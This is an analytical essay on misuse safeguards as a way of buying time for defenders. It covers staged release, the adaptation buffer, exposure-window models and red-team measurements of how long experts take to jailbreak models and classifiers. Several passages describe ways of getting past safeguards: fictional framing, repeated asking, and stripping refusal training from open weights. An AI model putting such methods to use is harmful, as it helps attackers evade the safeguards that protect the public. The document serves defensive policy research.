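# Delay as the purpose of AI misuse safeguards: buying time for societal defences

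## Safeguards that slow misuse instead of stopping it

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer takes to make its model harder to use for serious harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the models answer, ban suspicious accounts, and limit some systems to vetted customers. Much of this effort is aimed at preventing cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons, since a single success in either field could hurt a very large number of people. However, people find ways around safeguards, and other developers release similarly capable models with hardly any. One reply is that a safeguard can still be worth having if it delays misuse while others strengthen the likely targets.

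### What safeguards do and how they fail

In August 2026, OpenAI published a test in which it asked several of its models for advanced hacking help, such as chaining exploits together (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw). *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its standard safeguards on, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security professionals, completed 95 per cent. OpenAI was grading its own models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training in security work, so refusals may not account for the whole difference. Giving vetted defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets is usually called trusted access.

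A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for malware presented as part of a scene in a novel. An attacker may not need a jailbreak for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, as AISI points out, and a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. Refusal training stays in the model, but people who have the weights can often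 reverse it easily.

Keeping the weights private does not rule out misuse either. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that weights can leak, as Meta's Llama did one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request, and that some developers will choose not to use safeguards. The French company Mistral released some of its weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine moderation themselves. Even if one country makes safeguards compulsory, another will probably remain more permissive.

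Even a safeguard that nobody could break should not be expected to prevent misuse for ever, because it protects only the model it is built into. An attacker needs a fixed capability, such as writing a working exploit for a known flaw, rather than whatever the best current model can do. Other developers reach that capability later and more cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing; two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Another estimate they cite is that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3.

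Safeguards can delay misuse only where an AI model provides uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. A novice who could grow a virus with a chatbot's help, but not with textbooks and a search engine, would be getting uplift.

If a safeguard is meant to delay misuse, it can still have succeeded even if someone eventually breaks it. When a jailbreak is found after five months, the safeguard's value depends on whether people used that time to improve their defences. Saying that safeguards provide useful delay is a more modest claim than saying they prevent misuse, but it requires more assumptions, because people other than the developer must do most of the defensive work.

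### Staged release and the idea of buying time

OpenAI tried something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that looks harmless today. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the model's four sizes in stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months allowed OpenAI to study each size before releasing the next, while researchers worked on countermeasures and the public learned to mistrust what it read a little more. In May OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four sizes so that researchers could train detectors for models they could not yet run. *On the Opportunities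 and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the purpose of the staged release as being to "buy time".

It is hard to tell whether the extra time achieved much. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. It found no significant move from discussion to action, though Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Because so little misuse was visible, the episode cannot show that delaying misuse reduces harm.

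OpenAI only partly controlled the delay in releasing GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released the full version, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results from what OpenAI had already described and released.

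*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a general method in which developers use the time between stages to monitor malicious activity and study potential harms. Substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and developers do not always have that long. Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

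The same reasoning applies in biosecurity, where the stakes are far higher and it is clearer when the delay may end. Kevin Esvelt (2022) argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that once somebody identifies a virus that could start a new pandemic and publishes its genome, thousands of trained people could make it. He also estimated that a typical advance in laboratory techniques takes roughly one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates and 12 to 13 to reach high-school students, so a fixed capability becomes easier to acquire even without AI.

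In Esvelt's strategy of "delay, detect, defend", governments and scientists restrict access to dangerous information and materials while they build systems to detect any outbreak and protect people from infection. The restrictions are meant to last until the whole world has reliable means of containing pandemic viruses. In 2022 nobody had a credible example of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, so one way to delay was not to look for one. An AI company that has already trained a dangerous model no longer has the equivalent option of not creating it.

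### Adaptation as the other half

Bernardi and colleagues try to organise the ways people might use the extra time when the danger comes from AI. They describe harm from AI as the end of a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Safeguards and staged releases act on the development and spread of the capability. Measures that act later in the chain count as adaptation, which they divide into avoidance, defence and remedy.

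Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to steal a company's secrets by sending deceptive emails tailored to particular employees. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more costly, for instance by keeping staff names and contact details private. Defence makes the emails less likely to work once they arrive, by training staff, installing warning tools and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. Remedy limits the harm after the criminal gets in. For example, the company might have kept false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen material cannot rely on it.

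Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation in this sense is a reason to slow the spread only if it takes time and people will do some of it before the harm arrives. Bernardi and colleagues hold that adaptation usually benefits from deliberate planning. They point out that British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and road-safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians grew more careful.

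### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner connects delaying misuse with building societal defences. Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in technical safeguards. She agrees that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that present defences cannot reliably prevent them. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict and lasting denial of access will suffice.

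Her argument starts from two cost trends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any level of performance already reached keeps getting cheaper. She says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that cares about the frontier can therefore watch a few enormous clusters. But help with engineering smallpox or hacking the power grid requires a fixed level of capability, so a government that wants to deny people that help would have to watch more clusters every year.

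Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. If bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment, inspectors could begin with a handful of large facilities. But eventually, she said in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner*, they would be visiting a farmhouse because of traces of uranium in a couple of acres of soil. The controls would become more intrusive as they became less effective. Denial therefore cannot be the permanent plan, and the sensible course is to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the period between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its being widely available.

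Limited, targeted restrictions can lengthen this buffer by delaying its end. Toner counts the existing practice of keeping the newest models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, as one such restriction. Better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier. She welcomes trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people attempting steps towards a bioweapon, because defenders can learn from a clear result what to prepare for. In her view, the buffer for one capability had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had stated that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

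It is not obvious how much Toner and her opponents disagree. She reports that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want a delay of a year or two, which she supports. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, do mean indefinite denial. The intrusiveness of the controls does not by itself defeat their case, because someone who thinks a single attack could kill millions may accept them. Toner's stronger objection is that the controls would also stop working, which depends on costs continuing to fall.

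She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. She is pessimistic if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. In the Cognitive Revolution interview she added that a disaffected teenager can start using a new model far sooner than thousands of water, power and chemical plants can go through their old code. She therefore expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually favours the defence.

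Open-weight models trail the best closed ones mainly because their developers need time to catch up, and this lag would exist even if no one had ever thought about misuse. But it delays an attacker only if the closed model refuses to help him from the day it comes out. Safeguards on the closed model can rarely extend the delay beyond the lag, because the attacker can then use an open model instead. If an open model of equal ability appears six months later, even a flawless safeguard delays him by only six months.

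### "Preparation time" and the "defender's window"

Governments and AI companies now reason about hacking in much the same way. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and wrote that this gap gives defenders with access to the best closed systems "preparation time". A month earlier, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that models capable of serious cyber exploitation were months rather than years from broad availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The agencies mainly recommended the familiar measures of patching faster and controlling who has access to what.

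OpenAI calls the time available to defenders the "defender's window". In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage, and that open-weight models had since come within a few months of the frontier. The same month, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter backed by more than 150 organisations, referred to a limited window. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders such as water utilities and community banks. It hoped they would use the subsidised access within six months, and warned in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that the window would not stay open indefinitely.

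The fullest definition of the window came in October, when OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described it as a limited opportunity to give defenders advanced AI and strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. This is close to AISI's meaning. The accompanying blueprint also calls the window a brief period in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". That is a stronger claim, because defenders can have time to prepare without having an advantage. A consultation by the US National Academies, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, judged that advances in AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. It concluded that restricting access to the most advanced models may buy defenders time, but expected long-term security to depend more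 on resilient systems. OpenAI also sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt, which is a reason to look for independent support before accepting its claim that defenders will have an advantage.

### What the argument depends on

All these versions depend on the same four quantities, three of which are defined here. Notice is the time between defenders learning that a capability is coming and the point when attackers could have it. Delay is how much longer attackers have to wait for the capability because of a safeguard. Speed of defence is how quickly the people responsible can put protection in place once they start.

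A hypothetical example shows how these three combine. Suppose a group of hospitals needs eighteen months to replace its vulnerable systems, has ten months' notice before attackers could have the relevant capability, and starts work immediately. Without safeguards, the hospitals would be exposed for eight months. Safeguards that delayed the attackers by four months would halve that exposure. If the replacement took five years, the same delay would reduce the exposure by less than a tenth, and if it took nine months, the hospitals would be ready in time without any safeguards.

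Restrictions also burden people who mean no harm. A filter that keeps virology from a would-be terrorist may also keep it from students and from scientists fighting disease, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Vetting users does not remove the problem. In the OpenAI test that Shivam reports, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent of the advanced requests for approved defenders on the lower tier of trusted access, compared with 1.5 per cent for the public.

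## When a later date of access lowers total risk

Delaying an attack from March to September lowers total harm only if something else changes in between. Otherwise the same people carry out the same attack on the same target, and the burdens of the safeguard bring no benefit. The change needed depends on whether the danger builds up for as long as a situation lasts or comes all at once when the situation changes.

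### State risk and step risk

A state risk is a danger people face for as long as they stay in some situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives asteroids as an example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A step risk is a danger people face when moving from one situation to another, and it doesn't generally grow with the time the move takes. Toby Ord uses the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020) but prefers "transition risk" to "step risk".

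State risks are a reason to leave the dangerous situation quickly, but step risks are not in themselves a reason to hurry or to delay. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that if developing a new technology is like an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, changing its date does not change that chance. Lowering the risk would require never running the experiment or running it under better conditions.

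Misuse of AI can involve both kinds of risk. Once criminals have a model that writes working exploits, hospitals risk attack for every month they run unrepaired software. A delay removes months of this state risk if the hospitals still finish their repairs on the same date. But general access to the model may also set off a rush, in which attackers try it on every flaw they can find before anyone repairs them. A delay postpones the rush, and makes it less harmful only if defences have improved by then. Suppose the rush would have a 10 per cent probability of causing a disaster today, and this probability halves every two years as defences improve. A six-month delay would lower it to about 8.4 per cent, but it would stay at 10 per cent if nobody used those months to improve defences.

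People who want to slow AI as a whole rely on the same assumption. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. It would, but society might not use that time to prepare. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview about *The Precipice* that humanity's power had grown exponentially over several centuries without a corresponding growth in its wisdom or its ability to protect itself. If protection grows that slowly during a delay, developing superintelligence will be nearly as dangerous afterwards as it would have been before.

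### The exposure window

A small model makes the condition exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let T be the month in which attackers gain access to a fixed capability, and D the month in which the defences against it are complete. The exposure window, W, is the time between them:

W = D − T

A safeguard that adds d months of delay moves the attackers' access to T + d. What happens to D depends on the defenders. The conversion rate, φ (the Greek letter phi), is the number of months of exposure that each month of delay removes. The defences are then complete at D + (1 − φ)d, and the new exposure window is

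[D + (1 − φ)d] − (T + d) = W − φd

If defenders work at the same pace whether or not attackers have access, D does not change and φ is 1. This would be true of a water company replacing its control systems under a fixed five-year budget. If defenders start only when attackers gain access, D moves later by the full length of the delay and φ is 0. The window is then as long as before, so the objection that delay only postpones the harm is right here.

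Bernardi and colleagues similarly distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk, from reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears. In one of their examples of early action, DARPA and ARPA-H, the American government's advanced research agencies for defence and health, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws became widespread. They also mention smoking, where societies took decades to act after the harm was widely understood. Extra notice would therefore have achieved little.

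The conversion rate can also be negative, meaning that the delay lengthens the exposure. This could happen if the safeguard also kept the model from defenders, so that they fell behind in learning to use it. It could also happen if a hospital's managers heard that access to dangerous models was restricted and cancelled the replacement of their old machines.

The rate can also exceed 1. A security team might have 12 months of repairs to do, but have to spend half its time on break-ins once attackers have the capability. Without a delay, the repairs take 24 months. A six-month delay lets the team finish half of them undisturbed, and the other half takes 12 months after attackers gain access. The six-month delay therefore removes 12 months of exposure, so φ is 2.

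Suppose W is 24 months and each month of exposure brings a 1 per cent chance of a major attack. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for delays of six and twelve months.

| Conversion rate (φ) | Exposure after a 6-month delay | Chance of at least one attack | Exposure after a 12-month delay | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
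| 1 | 18 months | 16.5% | 12 months | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 21 months | 19.0% | 18 months | 16.5% |
| 0 | 24 months | 21.4% | 24 months | 21.4% |
| −0.5 | 27 months | 23.8% | 30 months | 26.0% |

A six-month delay at φ = 1 lowers the chance of an attack exactly as much as a twelve-month delay at φ = 0.5. A developer who cannot make a safeguard last longer could therefore achieve the same reduction by raising φ, that is, by getting defenders to use more of the time. Even at φ = 1, a six-month delay leaves the chance of an attack above three-quarters of its original level.

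If an attacker would have needed three months to learn to use the model anyway, and needs five months in total with the safeguard in place, then the delay d that the safeguard adds is only two months.

Once the defences are complete, further delay adds no protection. At φ = 1, a delay of 24 months closes the window, so the last six months of a 30-month restriction would only burden legitimate users. At φ = 0.5, closing the window takes 48 months, and at φ = 0 no delay is long enough. A restriction therefore has a natural end date if the defences can be completed and somebody can specify what complete defences would consist of. For example, an inspector could check whether every water company has installed a particular repair.

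### Defences that improve but are never complete

For most threats there is no such month D, because some machines never get the repair and some people never get the vaccine. It is more realistic to assume that vulnerability declines steadily without reaching zero.

Suppose that risk, meaning the expected number of attacks, is proportional each month to society's vulnerability, and that vulnerability halves every 24 months whether or not attackers have access. Delaying access by d months then removes the earliest and most dangerous months, which account for a share 1 − 2^(−d/24) of the total risk from the original date of access onwards. A six-month delay removes about 16 per cent of that risk, and a twelve-month delay about 29 per cent. If defenders use only half of a six-month delay, it is equivalent to a three-month delay and removes about 8 per cent.

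A delay can prevent about as many attacks when defence is slow as when it is fast, so these percentages are somewhat misleading in making delay look least useful where defence is slowest. If vulnerability halves only every five years, a six-month delay removes about 7 per cent of later risk, but the total risk is much larger. With a rate of attack that would start at 0.01 a month, the delay prevents 0.055 expected attacks when the half-life is two years and 0.058 when it is five. Slower defence leaves more danger after the delay. If one attack would be so bad that only the first matters, slow defence does make the delay less valuable, because the first attack will probably come anyway. The delay lowers the chance of any attack from 29 to 25 per cent with the two-year half-life, and from 58 to 55 per cent with the five-year one.

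In the extreme case, vulnerability never declines, perhaps because the capability gives attackers a permanent advantage. If the chance of an attack stays at 1 per cent a month, an attack is certain to come eventually, with or without a delay, but a delay would still give people some extra months before it.

### Slowing one technology or slowing everything

Economists have made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that slowing down is itself dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, both affiliated with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, study catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They call the probability of such a catastrophe per period the hazard rate, and measure total risk as the area under the hazard curve over time. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is overall. Moving through the dangerous levels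 faster leaves less time at each one, so total risk falls. If the hazard rate never falls enough for the total to be finite, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall a great deal at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again. A richer society will also usually give up more consumption for safety, which is another reason not to hold back growth. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

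A general slowdown delays defenders as well as attackers, which can lengthen the exposure window. Suppose attackers will gain access in ten months and the defences will be complete in 34, leaving 24 months of exposure. At half speed, access would come ten months later but the defences 34 months later, so the exposure would last 48 months and φ would be well below zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make clear that the result does not carry over to a delay that affects only one technology. In their example, the hazard rate is the product of a technology level and a vulnerability. The technology level grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time and a larger k means faster growth. The vulnerability falls as 1/(1 + t)² because of policies and tools that do not depend on the technology. Total risk, in the model's units, is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and infinite if k is 1 or more, which makes catastrophe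 certain. Faster growth raises the risk here because protection cannot be sped up to match the technology.

A misuse safeguard is closer to this second example. It delays attackers' access to one capability while engineers keep repairing software and factories keep making masks. The match isn't perfect, since some of those engineers may want to use the same model. But a proof that humanity should not slow all technology does not show that it would be wrong to keep an exploit-writing model from criminals for six months.

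Total risk also depends on whether danger persists when progress stops. A commenter on an earlier draft, titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, imagined growth halting for a thousand years. The draft appeared to imply that the hazard rate would stay constant, but the commenter expected it to fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The commenter's view is more plausible for software flaws, which people could keep repairing, than for nuclear weapons, which would still exist.

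*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes the principle of differential technological development from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of a catastrophe for the whole species, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, a government could get better vaccines before viruses become easy to design, without changing the date of any later technology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists changing the overall pace of AI and advancing beneficial AI first as two separate things policymakers could do by controlling computing power.

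The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people repairing them, so delaying the model would delay repairs too. But a developer can change the order in which people get access. Trusted access raises φ by letting defenders work with the model in the months before attackers get it.

### Which months are worth having

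The conversion rate can change during a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how long to wait before deploying a superintelligent system that might kill everyone. It deals with accidents involving the system itself, and much of its case for haste rests on the system curing diseases that kill people every day. But its account of how safety work proceeds is also relevant to misuse.

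Bostrom expects moderate progress before the system exists, because researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, he expects some weeks or months of very rapid progress, because they can test it and use it to help with the work. He then expects about a year of fairly fast progress before the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore a short pause between building the system and fully deploying it.

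Defenders may well have a similar experience. If they can try a new model on their own code, then in the first months of restricted access they should find many flaws that nobody knew to look for, and φ could be high. An equally long delay before anyone had the model would give them less to work on. φ may fall again late in a restriction, once the defenders who were going to act have done so and the rest are waiting for a budget or a law. A developer who relies on a single average rate would miss these changes and might hold a restriction for too long.

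Bostrom's calculations also show that the longest delays are worthwhile when safety improves at an intermediate rate. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it barely improves, except where the initial danger is so extreme that he would never deploy the system. He also describes a 2021 model by Binder in which it is best to stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard, the danger people face in the meantime. With misuse safeguards, people usually lose much less by waiting than in Bostrom's case, because most of them can still use the rest of what the model does.

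### Attackers who prepare while they wait

The calculations so far have assumed that a month without access prevents a month of attacks, but some attackers will wait. A group that wants to shut down a power grid may spend the delay studying the grid's operators and stealing passwords, so that it can strike as soon as it gets access to the model.

In the 24-month example, suppose that every attack the six-month delay prevented happens as soon as attackers gain access, in addition to the usual attacks. The 18 months of exposure then contain 24 months' worth of attacks, and the chance of at least one is back at 21.4 per cent even though φ is 1, the same as if defenders had made no use of the delay. If half of the postponed attacks happen, the chance is 19.0 per cent, as it would be at φ = 0.5 with no postponed attacks.

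It seems unlikely that every attack postponed by six months will still happen. In that time some groups will run out of money or quarrel, and the police will catch others. An angry student may have calmed down or found a job. A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, and a stored exploit becomes useless when the software's maker fixes the flaw. State agencies have salaried staff and long-term plans, which make waiting easier, so a delay should do less against them than against impulsive or poorly organised attackers. Even a patient group may find its target better protected when it attacks, as in the step-risk case.

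### A stronger model at the end of the delay

The right way to judge a delay is to compare what attackers have on a given date with what they would have had on that date without it. Attackers who wait six months may get a better model than the one the safeguard kept from them, so the delay can seem to have exchanged a small danger for a larger one. But if the better model was coming anyway, then without the delay they would have had the weaker model for six months and the better one after that.

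The delay is nevertheless worth less than the simple model implies, because it removes the months when only the weaker AI model would have been available. If the monthly chance of an attack is 0.5 per cent for the first six months and 1 per cent for the following 18, the chance of at least one attack is 19.0 per cent without the delay and 16.5 per cent with it. The reduction of 2.5 percentage points is about half of that in the simple model, where every month was equally dangerous.

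Blocking misuse creates a further problem if people learn to defend themselves mainly by being attacked. Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development could backfire, and two apply here. Progress in chips and algorithms may continue during the pause, so that capabilities leap ahead when it ends, and the world will not have adapted to weaker systems. A bank that has dealt with clumsy AI-written attacks for six months may be readier for competent ones than a bank that has seen none. Safeguards that block all misuse of weak models could therefore lower φ for strong ones. Developers can reduce this loss by telling defenders what people tried to do with the model, and defenders can rehearse attacks themselves, but I doubt either would alarm a bank's directors as much as a real theft.

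### Several threats at once

Defenders usually face several capabilities at once, and the same few people may have to deal with all of them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create challenges faster than society can implement solutions, and that harms left unchecked even temporarily may cause some irreversible damage.

Delaying attackers' access to a capability can reduce society's total exposure even if nobody prepares for it in advance. For example, a team might need 12 months to develop a defence against each of two capabilities, work on one at a time, and start only when attackers have them. If attackers get both at once, society is exposed to the first for 12 months and to the second for 24, a total of 36. If a safeguard delays the second by a year, the team can start on it as soon as it arrives, and the total falls to 24, one month less for each month of delay.

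The same reasoning can count against a delay. If the two capabilities are due a year apart and a safeguard delays only the earlier one, so that both arrive together, total exposure rises from 24 months to 36. A developer who looked only at the first capability would see no change in its exposure window and miss the extra year of exposure to the second.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a related result about growth, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the number of risky experiments under way, faster growth increases the risk from those experiments, and spacing them out reduces it. How far this applies to misuse depends on how much the defences against different threats overlap. Network security and vaccine production use different staff, so a cyber threat and a biological one could arrive together without much lengthening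 the work on either. But if two new kinds of cyberattack arrived in the same month, the same hospital technician would probably have to deal with both.

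## Slowing a single attacker

A safeguard on a hosted model slows an attacker even if it never stops him. He has to look for a jailbreak while the model refuses his requests and filters cut off its answers. If he sets off the filters too often, the developer may ban his account, and opening another takes longer where the developer checks customers' identities. His failed requests also leave a record for the developer's staff to investigate.

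Even when an attacker finds a jailbreak, it may make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested two jailbreaks on the company's model Claude Opus 4. On a set of hard science questions, the model answered 74.2 per cent correctly in normal use, 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under the other. If an attacker needed five correct answers and could not recognise a wrong one, the milder jailbreak would cut his chance of getting all five from 22 per cent to about 3 per cent. This assumes that the answers are independent and that he does not check them, as a careful person would. Some jailbreaks reduce accuracy less. Those that AISI developed for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

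### From extra time to prevention

Extra time prevents an attack only if the attacker gives up or someone catches him in the meantime. Suppose detection happens at a constant rate of m per week. If a safeguard makes an attempt take t weeks longer, the probability that someone catches the attacker in that time is

1 − e^(−mt)

where e^(−mt) is the chance that nobody notices him. As an invented example, let m be 0.05 per week, so that an attacker goes unnoticed for 20 weeks on average. If the safeguard costs him seven hours of work, and so one extra day, the chance of catching him in that day is 0.7 per cent. If it costs him eight weeks, the chance is 33 per cent.

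The 33 per cent applies only to attackers who would not have been caught without the safeguard. If an attempt takes 20 weeks without it, about 37 attackers in 100 finish unnoticed. The safeguard's eight-week delay reduces that to about 25, so it prevents about 12 attacks in every 100 attempts.

The detection rate, m, probably isn't constant, because searching for a jailbreak is more conspicuous than reading about chemistry. If m were ten times higher on the day of the search, the chance of detection that day would be about 7 per cent. Better monitoring can therefore achieve as much as making the search longer. But detection helps only if it leads to an effective response. A banned user can go to another company, whereas a report to the police may end the attempt.

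Other attackers give up before anyone catches them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate the effect of extra time on a novice's chance of success. Experts first estimate how that chance grows with the time he spends using an unguarded model, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. A red team, which is a group of people who try to break the safeguards on the developer's behalf, then measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. If an unguarded user makes Q requests a week, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) weeks, the two chances of success are related by

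p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. If he would have needed ten weeks and the safeguards delay him by four, he now needs fourteen, and the attempt fails if he is willing to spend only twelve.

The calculation also includes account bans. Banning the testers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded hours. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its output depends heavily on the experts' guesses about novices' patience.

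### How long experts take to break safeguards

Most of the measurements concern universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these matter most for chemical and biological weapons because novices need help with many steps and can't check the answers. A single answer that gets past the safeguards is therefore of little use to them.

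AISI compared how well two leading models, released six months apart, resisted attempts to get help with biological misuse. Its expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but it expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop one like that used on the second model.

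The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies widely with the topic and the developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that his team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Recent models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies called time a rough metric and attributed the progress in making models harder to break mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The Decoder reports that in a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied.

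Anthropic has published the largest trials, which test separate AI models called classifiers. The classifiers read what the user asks and what the main model answers, and can stop an answer partway through. To train them, Anthropic lists what content is permitted and forbidden, then has an AI model generate examples of both.

For the first trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, 183 of them actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, the prototype being tested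 also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version for a week in February 2025, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than real misuse because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could discover only by following the instructions, and because Anthropic did not patch the system during the week.

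Cunningham and colleagues later tested four versions of the classifiers, again with eight questions. In the table, a break is serious if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and universal if it did so for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal breaks | Average time to find a universal break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
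| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | None found |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | None found |

The production version had an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and its one serious break took 30 hours to find. It may well be the strongest of the four versions, but the testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence for that. If universal jailbreaks were as common as in the oldest version, and the testers equally skilled, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

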